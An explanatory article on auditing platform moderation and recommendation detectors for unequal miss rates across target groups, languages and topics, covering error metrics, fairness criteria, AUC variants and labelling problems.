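# Auditing platform recommendation and moderation systems for uneven detection failures across user groups and topics

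## What platforms detect and what a missed detection is

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok publish rules about what people may post, and they rely mostly on software to find posts that break them. A detector is any automated system that decides whether a post breaks a rule or scores how likely it is to. It may compare files against a list or run a large language model. Detectors sometimes flag harmless posts and sometimes fail to flag harmful ones. A harmful post that a detector fails to flag is a false negative, or a miss.

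A detector may miss a larger share of harmful posts for some groups, topics or languages than for others. It could catch most threats in English but few in Amharic, or most abuse against women but little of the abuse against Roma. In an audit for uneven detection failures, auditors try to find and measure such gaps, usually by comparing these shares. They first need to know which system missed a post, because a post passes through several before it reaches an audience.

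### One post, from upload to feed

Suppose someone uploads a short video to TikTok with a caption that refers to a religious minority by a code word for vermin. Automated checks run before anyone else can see the video, according to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general.

One of these checks is hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and the platform compares it with the fingerprints of material that someone has already judged illegal or harmful. According to TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety staff, platforms often keep their own hash databases, and outside groups such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children maintain others. The method suits child sexual abuse imagery because practically no context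 would make a known image acceptable. It cannot detect a video that nobody has seen before, so the invented video passes.

Altered copies are harder to match correctly than exact ones. An example in Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) has three images: a false public-health headline, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a near-identical version in which two changed words make the headline true. A system will miss the screenshot if its matching is too strict and remove the true headline if its matching is too loose.

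The video also goes through classifiers, which are models trained on past examples to recognise a kind of violation. TikTok runs them on images (to spot weapons or hate symbols, for instance), audio and text, and has begun to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, for some of this work. If none of these systems finds a problem, the video goes live. When that video breaks the rules, this is the simplest kind of missed detection. A caption in code may well be missed this way, because the word may not be on any keyword list and nothing in the pictures looks hateful.

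Suppose a classifier does flag the caption. TikTok removes a video automatically only when the system is highly confident, in clear-cut matters such as nudity or youth safety, and sends other suspected violations to a human moderator. If the moderator doesn't know the code word and clears the video, it goes up because of human error, even though the classifier flagged it correctly. Review can also be delayed. Meta (2024) ranks posts for human review by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, so a flagged post with a small audience may stay in the queue for a while.

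Once the video is up, viewers can report it, but a report doesn't guarantee that a person will look. At Meta, software handles some reports on its own and can decide to do nothing, so a reported post may only go back to the kind of system that missed it the first time. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says the news site Futurism found Meta failing to remove AI-generated videos of child abuse even when users reported them. An outsider can't tell whether a detector or a person let those through. TikTok also sends some videos with high view counts back to moderators. This is sensible because missing those videos would affect the most people, but it presumably does less for a group whose abusers write for a small audience in a language with few speakers.

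The platform decides separately whether to recommend the video. *Recommendation Guidelines* (Rosen, 2020) explains that Meta's apps leave some content up but don't recommend it to users. TikTok also has eligibility standards for the For You feed, its stream of recommended videos. Topics that can make a video ineligible include hate speech, disordered eating and misinformation. Detectors can fail here too, so TikTok may recommend a video that it was right to leave up but should have kept out of the feed.

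A platform may detect a harmful post without removing it. Meta, for example, uses one model to predict whether a post is hate speech and a separate system to decide whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. If a harmful post is still online, the detector may have missed it, but it is also possible that a reviewer wrongly cleared it, that it is waiting in a queue, or that the platform has quietly stopped recommending it. An auditor who counts all of these as misses will overstate the detector's failure rate. A post's absence from recommendations doesn't show that a detector flagged it either, since TikTok keeps every video by a user under 16 out of the For You feed. Auditors also have to say whether they are scoring a single classifier or the whole platform, because if a text classifier misses a video's caption but an image model catches the video, only the text classifier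 has missed it.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Once an auditor has chosen a detector and has human judgements of which posts are harmful (reference labels), every post falls into one of four categories. The counts here are invented and assume a detector that has judged 10,000 posts.

| | Detector flags it | Detector doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful post** | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 500 |
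| **Harmless post** | 190 (false positives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,500 |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful posts that the detector misses (100 out of 500, or 20%). Recall is the share of harmful posts that it flags (400 out of 500, or 80%), so recall and FNR always add up to 100%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags (190 out of 9,500, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful (400 out of 590, or about 68%).

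Many detectors produce a score, and the platform picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. If the counts in the table come from a threshold of 0.8, lowering it to 0.5 might catch 450 of the harmful posts, halving the FNR to 10%, but wrongly flag 760 harmless ones. That is 50 fewer misses and 570 more wrongful flags, which become wrongful removals if the platform deletes whatever the detector flags. At 0.95, the detector might flag 250 harmful posts and only 19 harmless ones, which raises precision to 93% but misses half of the harmful posts. Moving the threshold on a given detector reduces one kind of error and increases the other, while a better detector can reduce both.

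A system can therefore have both high precision and a high FNR, which matters because precision is the measure Meta publishes. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta introduced "enforcement precision", the percentage of its removals that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts this at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Missed posts don't enter this calculation because they were never removed. TikTok similarly reports that, in 2024, over 96% of what its automated systems removed came down before it had any views, which measures speed only among the posts those systems caught.

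### How an average hides a group

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the detector classifies correctly, is even less useful. It is 97.1% in the table, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 95%, because 95% of the posts are harmless.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 450 of the 500 harmful posts attack one group of people (the posts' target group) and 50 attack a smaller group. The detector catches 390 of the 450 and 10 of the 50, so its FNR is 13% for the larger target group and 80% for the smaller. If it got worse and missed all 50, accuracy would fall only from 97.1% to 97.0%, which would probably go unnoticed. Overall recall would fall from 80% to 78%, which could easily be dismissed as noise. The failure becomes clear only when the auditor computes a separate FNR for each group. Fairness criteria disagree, however, about which error rates should be equal.

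Before 2025, researchers studying unequal errors concentrated on harmless posts that detectors wrongly flagged. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", because those words appeared so often in the abusive training comments. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive as other tweets. Interest in uneven misses grew alongside this work. The 2018 paper already included a measure of them, which adds up the differences between the FNR for each identity term and the overall FNR, and a matching measure for false positives.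 Both papers predate moderation by LLM, and their numbers don't carry over to current systems.

### The move to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI for content enforcement and rely less on the outside firms that supply reviewers. It said the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it has consistently outperformed current methods. People still make the final decision on some matters, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

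The early results Meta released with the announcement cover scams, impersonation, account takeovers and sexual solicitation. On solicitation, the AI caught twice as many violations as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the results covers hate speech or harassment, and none is broken down by language or target group. The 98% figure can't substitute for such a breakdown, because a system can process a language and still miss most of the harmful posts in it.

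The change seems to have happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises a Financial Times report, LLMs had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta was aiming for nine in ten for certain content types by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the same report, dates the replacement of the first half to 2025 and adds that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions. If so, abuse that reviewers overlooked in a particular language may have entered the training data labelled as harmless.

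Critics outside the company worry about those same places. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the international civil-society network APC, argues that Meta's 2026 staff cuts will hurt users in the Global South most, and points to years of understaffing and slow responses there. Its argument is based on Meta's record under the old arrangements, and it reports no measured miss rate for the new ones.

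In November 2026 Meta employees took complaints to the Guardian. According to Harrison Dupré's account of that report, they described a "mess" in which AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and the remaining teams are two-thirds or even half their former size. They complained of wrongful removals, which aren't evidence of missed detections, although a detector that misreads a language could plausibly also miss violations. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more actual violations.

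Even if Meta's numbers are accurate, they are averages, with no breakdown by group or language. They are also relative, so finding 10% more could mean going from 50 in every 100 harmful posts to 55, or from 80 to 88. The average can also improve while detection gets worse for one group or language. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful posts, 900 are in English and 100 are in a smaller language. Human reviewers find 600 of the English posts and 60 of the others, or 660 in all. The new system finds 696 and 30, or 726 in all, which is exactly 10% more. The FNR falls from 33% to 23% in English but rises from 40% to 70% in the smaller language. Meta's reply gives no reason to think that this has happened, but the average figures can't rule it out.

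There is some published evidence that LLMs reduce misses. In its enforcement report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits them with closing gaps in the detection of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. The prevalence of such content there (its share of all content views) fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in two quarters. That figure is global too. Meta had also said in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that AI tools would help to measure prevalence from the next reports on, so part of the fall might come from the change in measurement.

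The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, responded to the March announcement within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of better moderation in low-resource languages, which have little text to train a model on. They also warned that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. In October the Board opened a wider inquiry into how any company should use LLMs for moderation, described in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It invited public comments on topics including low-resource languages and ways to test and audit the systems. The Board will base its guidance partly on its early access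 to Meta's LLM system, but that access is confidential, so outside auditors can't yet check any error rates by language it may have seen.

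## Choosing the groups and the error measure

Comparing error rates between user groups requires first defining the groups. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022) point out in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* that research on fair algorithms mostly deals with decisions such as hiring, where each record concerns one person. A post involves more people. The people who wrote the posts being judged are the author group, the people who see them are the audience group, and the people a harmful post attacks are its target group.

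### Target, author and audience

The distinction matters because the two kinds of error hurt different people. A miss harms the target and often the audience while the author goes unpunished, whereas a wrongful flag harms the author. To audit for under-enforcement, Neumann and colleagues recommend comparing false negatives across groups chosen according to whose harm is at issue. One of their examples is Facebook, which reportedly relaxed some of its misinformation standards after conservatives complained of bias. Conservative authors then faced less scrutiny, but conservative readers became more likely to see misinformation.

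A detector can have equal error rates across one kind of group and unequal rates across another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 harmful posts attack women and 500 attack Muslims, and the detector misses 100 of each. Its FNR is 20% for both target groups, so an auditor who compared only those groups would find no disparity. But 200 of these 1,000 posts circulate mainly among teenagers, and the detector misses 80 of them (40%), compared with 120 of the 800 that circulate among adults (15%).

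There is a real case in *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), which tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. Members of those communities had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, for instance as a sign of pride or affection among themselves. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged nearly all the insulting posts, so it would do very well in a comparison of misses by target group. It also flagged every one of the reclaimed posts, which is about as badly as a detector can treat the same people as authors. (Its developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, which may explain part of this.)

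Reducing false flags can increase missed violations. After Chance and Chang amended the policy of Google's ShieldGemma model to say that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's average violation score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts. It also fell by 0.06 on insulting posts, which makes the model more likely to miss them.

Part of the problem is that a detector usually receives only the text. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the study that produced those 300 posts, compared community members' judgements with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit that is being phased out. For two of the three slurs, the scores were more consistent with assuming that the post's author was an outsider. Supplying the author's identity may not help much. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested this and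 found only limited improvement, and its results suggest that the models under-detected harmful uses of slurs by outsiders.

### Assigning posts to groups

Where a platform holds no record of its users' ethnicity, religion or sexuality, the auditor has to assign groups in some other way.

For target groups, annotators can read each post and record whom it attacks. This needs no data about users, and it works at scale. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released nearly 2 million labelled comments, 450,000 of which are annotated with the identities they mention. Searching for keywords takes less work but can produce a badly wrong error rate. Suppose 200 posts attack a group, 120 by name and 80 in code, and the detector misses 12 of the first and 48 of the second. The true FNR is 30%, but an auditor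 who searches for the group's name will find only the first 120 posts and report 10%. This pattern is plausible. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services and examined a sample of their misses by hand. Depending on the service, 8% to 15% of the sampled misses paraphrased the group's name.

Author groups are harder to identify, because the post may contain no sign of who wrote it. Some researchers ask people which group they belong to. This is probably the most accurate method for those who answer, but they may not post like those who don't. Others infer the group from dialect, although many African Americans don't write in African-American English, and some other people do. It helps to use both methods. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the 2019 study of racial bias in hate speech detection did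 this, and found similar bias against tweets by self-identified African Americans and tweets in African-American English.

Random mistakes in assigning groups make a gap look smaller. If the true FNRs are 10% and 30%, and a fifth of the posts assigned to each group belong in the other, the auditor will measure 14% and 26%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. So finding no gap between roughly inferred groups is weak evidence that there is none. But as the keyword example shows, mistakes may not be random, and then they could make the gap look either smaller or larger.

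When the groups are audiences, auditors often have to use region or language as a proxy for group membership. Platforms generally have this information, but it is crude. A low false negative rate in Hungary wouldn't show that the detector works on the content Roma users there see, and Portuguese is spoken in several countries with different slurs.

Broad groups also hide differences within them. Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences and found that "gay" raised hate scores by 0.24 on average compared with its majority counterpart, while the broader LGBTQ+ label raised them by only 0.05. This supports using finer groups, including intersecting ones such as Muslim women or disabled immigrants, but finer groups contain fewer posts. One dataset in the same audit supplied 6,170 comments about women but only 130 about Latinx people, of which 65 were harmful.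 With so few, each miss moves the FNR by 1.5 points, and splitting them by gender would leave around 30 in each group. An audit of 2,400 harmful posts across eight target groups, five languages and three categories has 120 cells, with an average of 20 posts in each. Auditors do better to choose in advance a few intersections where they have some reason to expect problems, and to collect extra posts for those.

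### Content categories

Auditors who compare topics face a similar problem because providers define topics differently. At the time of the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon's service had a category called "hate speech" and Perspective had "identity attack". Microsoft's had "offensive", "profanity" and two sexual categories, while Google's mixed "derogatory" and "toxic" with subjects such as finance and politics. The researchers identified the categories that matched each dataset's labels and took the highest score among them, which seems reasonable. At a fixed threshold, however, each extra category can only add flags, so a service with many matching categories will tend to show fewer misses and more wrongful flags.

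Categories with the same name may not mean the same thing. According to Chance and Chang, the "hate" category of Meta's LlamaGuard 3 covers content that demeans or dehumanises people because of their personal characteristics, whereas ShieldGemma's policy explicitly mentions racial slurs and WildGuard's documentation doesn't define hate speech.

Such details change the number of misses. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on HateCheck, a set of short English sentences written to test hate speech detectors. When they added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt, one model, Hy4 Preview, missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had caught before. The definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and the model's output gave that as the reason. HateCheck still labels those sentences hateful, so whether they count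 as misses depends on which definition the auditor uses.

A platform records a violation category only for the posts it acts on, so an auditor who sorts posts by those categories will leave out the violations the platform missed. Someone has to assign categories independently of the platform and decide how to classify a threat that also contains a slur. If the annotator labels it hate speech and the detector flags it as harassment, the detector has caught a violation but missed the hate speech.

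### Measuring a gap in misses

The most direct test is whether the FNR is the same in each group:

FNR(A) = FNR(B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave this condition the name "equal opportunity", and stated it in terms of recall:

P(flagged | harmful, group A) = P(flagged | harmful, group B)

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" addresses decisions such as loans, where people who would repay should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. In moderation, the benefit is having an abusive post flagged, and it goes to the person the post attacks.

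Suppose that 1,000 harmful posts attack group A and the detector misses 100 of them, while 200 attack group B and it misses 40. The false negative rate is 10% for A and 20% for B. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2, so the detector is twice as likely to miss a post attacking B as one attacking A.

Other measures can make the same disparity look much smaller. Recall is 90% for A and 80% for B, a ratio of 0.89. The pooled FNR is 140 out of 1,200, or 11.7%, which is close to A's rate because A supplies most of the posts. Counting misses makes A look worse off, since A has 100 and B has 40.

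Neither the difference nor the ratio between two FNRs is enough by itself. An increase from 1% to 2% doubles the FNR but means only one more missed post in every hundred violating posts. An increase from 40% to 50% means ten more, although the ratio is only 1.25. Readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio if the auditor reports both FNRs.

The recall ratio is a poor substitute for comparing miss rates because it barely changes when misses are rare. Hardt and colleagues mention an "80% rule" from the legal literature, under which one group's rate of positive decisions may be as low as 0.8 times another's. Applied to recall, that rule would pass a detector that misses 5% of the attacks on one group and 24% of those on another, since 76% is exactly four-fifths of 95%.

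### Why the criteria conflict

Equal opportunity ignores harmless posts. A stricter criterion from Hardt and colleagues, equalised odds, requires the groups to have the same FPR as well as the same FNR. A third candidate is equal precision, also called predictive parity:

P(harmful | flagged, group A) = P(harmful | flagged, group B)

Suppose group A also has 9,000 harmless posts and group B has 9,800, so that each group has 10,000 posts and the base rates of harmful posts are 10% and 2%. Suppose the detector improves until, in both groups, it misses 10% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then meets equalised odds exactly, but its precision is 91% in A (900 correct flags and 90 wrong ones) and 65% in B (180 correct and 98 wrong).

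Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained this with an equation that links the four quantities, where p is the base rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same FNR but different base rates p, their FPRs must differ unless the detector is perfect. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that its precision was equal for both groups. Both claims could be true because the base rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

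FNR and precision can both be equal across groups if the FPRs are allowed to differ, as *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes. To achieve this in the example, the detector would have to wrongly flag only 18 of B's harmless posts instead of 98. A platform that couldn't build such an accurate detector might raise the threshold for B instead, but it would then miss more attacks on B.

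Error rates can differ between groups even when the score is calibrated, meaning that a given score implies the same probability in either group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of such a score where the groups' base rates are 50% and 30%. At a single threshold of 0.5, precision is similar (73.1% and 68.5%), but the false negative rate is 28.2% in the first group and 52.6% in the second. In moderation, this would mean worse protection for the group with the lower share of harmful posts, even though nobody intended to treat it differently. A separate threshold for each group can equalise the error rates.

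Equal FNR fits best if the question is whether a detector leaves some targets unprotected. People under attack want to know how likely the platform is to catch the posts that attack them, which precision doesn't measure. An auditor can also compute the FNR for a target group from the attacks on that group alone. The FPR and precision also require harmless posts, which have no target, so an auditor who wants either measure for Muslims, for example, must first decide which harmless posts count as being about Muslims.

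Equal FNR alone is too easy to satisfy, though, because a detector that flags every post has an FNR of zero for every group. Hartmann and colleagues found something close to this when they gave Google's service 400 test sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful. It flagged 385, so it missed at most 15 of the 200 hateful sentences but also flagged at least 185 of the 200 others. An auditor should therefore report the FPR alongside the FNR, using harmless posts that mention the group.

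### Parity ratios

It is tempting to fold both errors into one number. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, propose two such numbers for comparing a language with English. One is the F1 parity ratio, which divides the F1 score in that language by the F1 score in English. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + wrongful flags + misses)

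Their other measure, the equalised-odds ratio, takes the smaller of two fractions:

min(lower recall / higher recall, lower FPR / higher FPR)

A value of 1 means perfect equity and 0 means perfect inequity. Both measures can be applied to groups A and B, with A in place of English. In the table, A always has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, and only B's rates change.

| | B: FNR 20%, FPR 1% | B: FNR 10%, FPR 1% | B: FNR 18%, FPR 0% |
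|---|---|---|---|
| **FNR difference** | 10 points | 0 points | 8 points |
| **FNR ratio** | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| **F1 parity ratio** | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| **Equalised-odds ratio** | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the middle column, the two groups have identical error rates, but F1 is about 0.90 in A and 0.75 in B because B has fewer harmful posts and the same rate of wrongful flags. The F1 ratio therefore shows a gap even when the error rates are equal. Halving B's misses, from the first column to the second, raises the ratio only from 0.77 to 0.83.

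The last column is worse. B's FNR is 8 points higher than A's, but B has no wrongful flags, and these differences cancel out to give an F1 ratio of 1.00. The equalised-odds ratio for the same detector is 0, the worst possible value, because B's FPR of zero makes the second fraction zero. Neither ratio shows that the detector misses nearly twice as many attacks on B as on A.

Something similar can happen with real data. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly every detector it tested failed to classify hate speech against gay people accurately. Perspective made 87 correct hate flags in this group and 508 false ones. Its precision was therefore about 15%, which would lower F1 even if it had missed no hate speech.

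Mukherjee and Mathew call F1 parity a "crude view", useful only for the same or similar models on similar tasks and datasets, and equalised odds a "directional reference point". Under those conditions the case for these ratios is fairly good. If the test sets for two languages contain the same share of harmful posts, equal error rates produce equal F1 scores, so a low ratio is a sign that the error rates differ. Most model providers use F1, and an outsider may have no other measure available. A ratio of 0.5 on comparable test sets would be a good reason to examine the lower-scoring language next, though the auditor would still have to find out whether the detector was missing harmful posts or flagging harmless ones.

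### Measures without a threshold

All the measures so far depend on where the platform sets its threshold. To compare the underlying scores, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Borkan and colleagues adapted it to groups in several ways:

- **Subgroup AUC** uses only the harmful and harmless posts that mention the group.
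- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmful posts about the group with harmless posts about everyone else. A low value means that attacks on the group score below other people's harmless posts, so many thresholds would miss them.
- **BPSN AUC** compares harmless posts about the group with harmful posts about everyone else. A low value points to wrongful flags.

Subgroup AUC can be perfect while a detector misses everything. If all attacks on B score 0.6 and all harmless posts about B score 0.2, the subgroup AUC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.7 the FNR is 100%. For shifts like this Borkan and colleagues also define a positive average equality gap:

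1/2 − P(a harmful post about others scores higher than a harmful post about the group)

The measure runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a negative value means that attacks on the group tend to score lower. A value of zero guarantees equal recall at some threshold, but that may not be the threshold in use.

An older measure, pinned AUC, is computed on a mixture of posts about the group and an equally large random sample of all posts. It can change with the balance of harmful and harmless posts about the group, even when the model stays the same. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* by removing half the harmless comments containing the word "gay" from a test set, which raised the pinned AUC for that word from 0.87 to 0.91. Hartmann and colleagues avoided this distortion by using pinned AUC on data with equal numbers of hateful and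 harmless posts in every group.

The results of that audit also show why a threshold-free measure can't replace the FNR. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective ranked the posts much better than Google's service, with an AUC of 83% against 65%. Yet Perspective missed 75% of the hateful posts, while Google's service missed only 36%. Perspective wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless posts, against 39% for Google's service, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more hateful posts without wrongly flagging too many harmless ones. AUC can help reveal a badly set threshold, but how well a system protects the people under attack depends on the threshold in use. AUC also can't be computed for systems that return a decision without a score, as LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard did when Chance and Chang ran them.

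### When one group's posts are harder to detect

A platform could object that a gap in FNR comes from differences in the posts rather than from the detector. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that if one group's data contain many more borderline cases, its error rates will be higher, and the auditor can't infer bias from them.

Differences in difficulty could account for the whole gap between A and B. Suppose the detector misses 5% of open attacks and 30% of coded ones, whichever group they target. Of the 1,000 attacks on A, 800 are open and 200 coded, so it misses 40 open and 60 coded attacks, or 100 in all. Of the 200 attacks on B, 80 are open and 120 coded, so it misses 4 open and 36 coded attacks, or 40 in all. These are the original FNRs of 10% and 20%, even though the detector treats similar posts the same way. We can't tell from the overall rates which explanation is right. Hardt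 and colleagues proved more generally that quite different causes can produce exactly the same joint statistics of group, outcome and prediction.

The usual reply is to compare the groups within matched levels of difficulty, open attacks with open attacks and coded with coded. Chouldechova notes that any of the fairness criteria can be applied in this conditional way. Wang and Song took matching about as far as it can go. They used 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical wording for seven target groups, so that only the name of the group changes, and calculated an excess error for each group:

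excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six groups)

Each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, which on the hateful templates gives an excess false negative rate (FNR). For women, the excess was 8.3 percentage points with Hy4 Preview and 4.4 with DeepSeek Flash, although both models had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless posts left alone) above 95%. For example, Hy4 Preview let through "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about trans people, a difference that unequal difficulty can't explain. The excess was far smaller in the other two models, one of which missed only two of the hateful sentences about women.

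Matching also shrank some apparent gaps. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the matched templates, its excess FPR for Black people was 3.6 points. Most of its wrongful flags had come from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

These are short artificial sentences in English, and all four models come from Chinese companies, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to live posts or to other models. The method also isolates the effect of naming one group instead of another, so it leaves out any disadvantage that comes from the way people attack a group. If abuse of B is mostly coded, B's members still see 20% of it get through, even though the detector would do equally badly with coded abuse of A. The unmatched FNR measures how well the detector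 protects each group, while the matched one helps to explain the gap, so an audit needs both.

The auditor must also define difficulty without looking at the detector's results. Suitable features include the presence of a slur, the length of the post, or whether it names its target, as long as human readers record them beforehand. If "difficult" just means "what the detector tends to miss", any gap will appear to be due to difficulty once posts are matched on it.

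## Deciding which posts count as harmful

Every false negative rate (FNR) depends on reference labels, which record someone's judgement of which posts are harmful. If these labels are less accurate for one group or language than for another, the audit may miss a real gap in detection or report a false one.

### How labels can create a gap

Suppose an auditor tests a detector on 1,000 posts in each of two languages. In each language, 100 posts are harmful and 900 are harmless. The detector misses 10 of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 9 of the harmless ones, so its actual false negative rate (FNR) is 10% in both languages.

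In language A, the annotators label every post correctly. In language B, they also mark 5% of the harmless posts as harmful, perhaps because they mistake local slang for abuse, and they do this independently of the detector. That adds 45 posts to the 100. The detector flags only 1% of the 45, so about 44.6 of them look like misses:

apparent FNR in B = (10 + 44.6) / (100 + 45) = 38%

The audit would report an FNR of 38% in B and 10% in A for a detector that works equally well in both.

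This problem gets worse as harmful posts become rarer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a test of AI models on posts from the social network Bluesky, human annotators found only 2.7% of a random sample unsafe. At that base rate, the annotators in language B would raise the apparent FNR to about 67%, compared with 14% if half of the posts were harmful.

Equal error rates across groups on faulty labels don't show that the rates would be equal on correct labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if the rates of both kinds of labelling error differ between two groups, a classifier that meets equalised odds on the faulty labels can't also meet it on correct ones, unless it does no better than chance.

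### Choosing the standard

The example assumes that each post has a correct label, which depends on the standard the auditor uses. This can be the platform's written rule, a law, or the definition that comes with a dataset. The written rule is the natural choice for checking whether a platform enforces what it has promised. Laws can vary by place. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but not in the United States, so the same undetected post could count as a miss in Germany but not in the United States. A dataset's definition lets an auditor compare several platforms' detectors, but a platform can fairly object that its detector was never meant to catch some of the posts the definition covers.

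Outsiders usually see only the public version of a platform's rule. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest turns its public guidelines into more detailed internal policies. Its specialists label a "golden set" of posts against those policies, and Pinterest ties each label to a fixed version of the policy. The version matters because a later policy may allow a post that was labelled a violation, and a detector that doesn't flag the post would then wrongly appear to have missed one.

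A platform's past moderation decisions, like its violation categories, leave out the posts it missed, so they can't replace independent labels. The decisions aren't fully reliable either. In the Bluesky study, annotators rated as unsafe only about 84% of the posts the platform had moderated.

### Who does the labelling

Experts and ordinary users can disagree widely about what is harmful. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had raters in the United States judge the safety of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. They discarded 19 raters for poor work, and the remaining 104 had each rated every conversation. Trust and safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. Only the experts considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in 4%. A detector that reproduced the crowd's majority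 perfectly would have an FNR of zero against the crowd's labels but would miss 105 conversations that the experts considered unsafe. The people in these conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot, so the disagreement may be smaller for ordinary posts.

Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing or slurs. The higher annotators scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts (a correlation of −0.57). More conservative annotators also found them less racist (−0.44). Race made less difference. Black annotators rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.59 for white annotators, and the two groups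 did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

The researchers then ran a study closer to an ordinary labelling job, in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The association with racist beliefs appeared again, but the one with politics didn't. Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts also matched the ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs better than those of other annotators. If such annotators supplied the reference labels, the detector would appear more accurate than it is.

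So an auditor who balances the annotators by race may still choose a group whose beliefs are skewed. *Who and What?* (2026) also suggests that demographic quotas aren't enough. The only annotator traits that predicted toxicity labels in all three splits of its data were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the post and whether they wanted it removed. Those attitudes are close to the toxicity judgment itself, though, so they don't explain much.

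Disagreement between countries is easier to measure when everyone judges the same material. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) presented 300 memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Each version was labelled by at least five native speakers, from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China respectively, using a United Nations definition of hate speech. On average, the majority labels of two countries matched on 74% of the memes, but those of the United States and India matched on only 67%. On memes about transgender people, American and Chinese labels matched 42% of the time.

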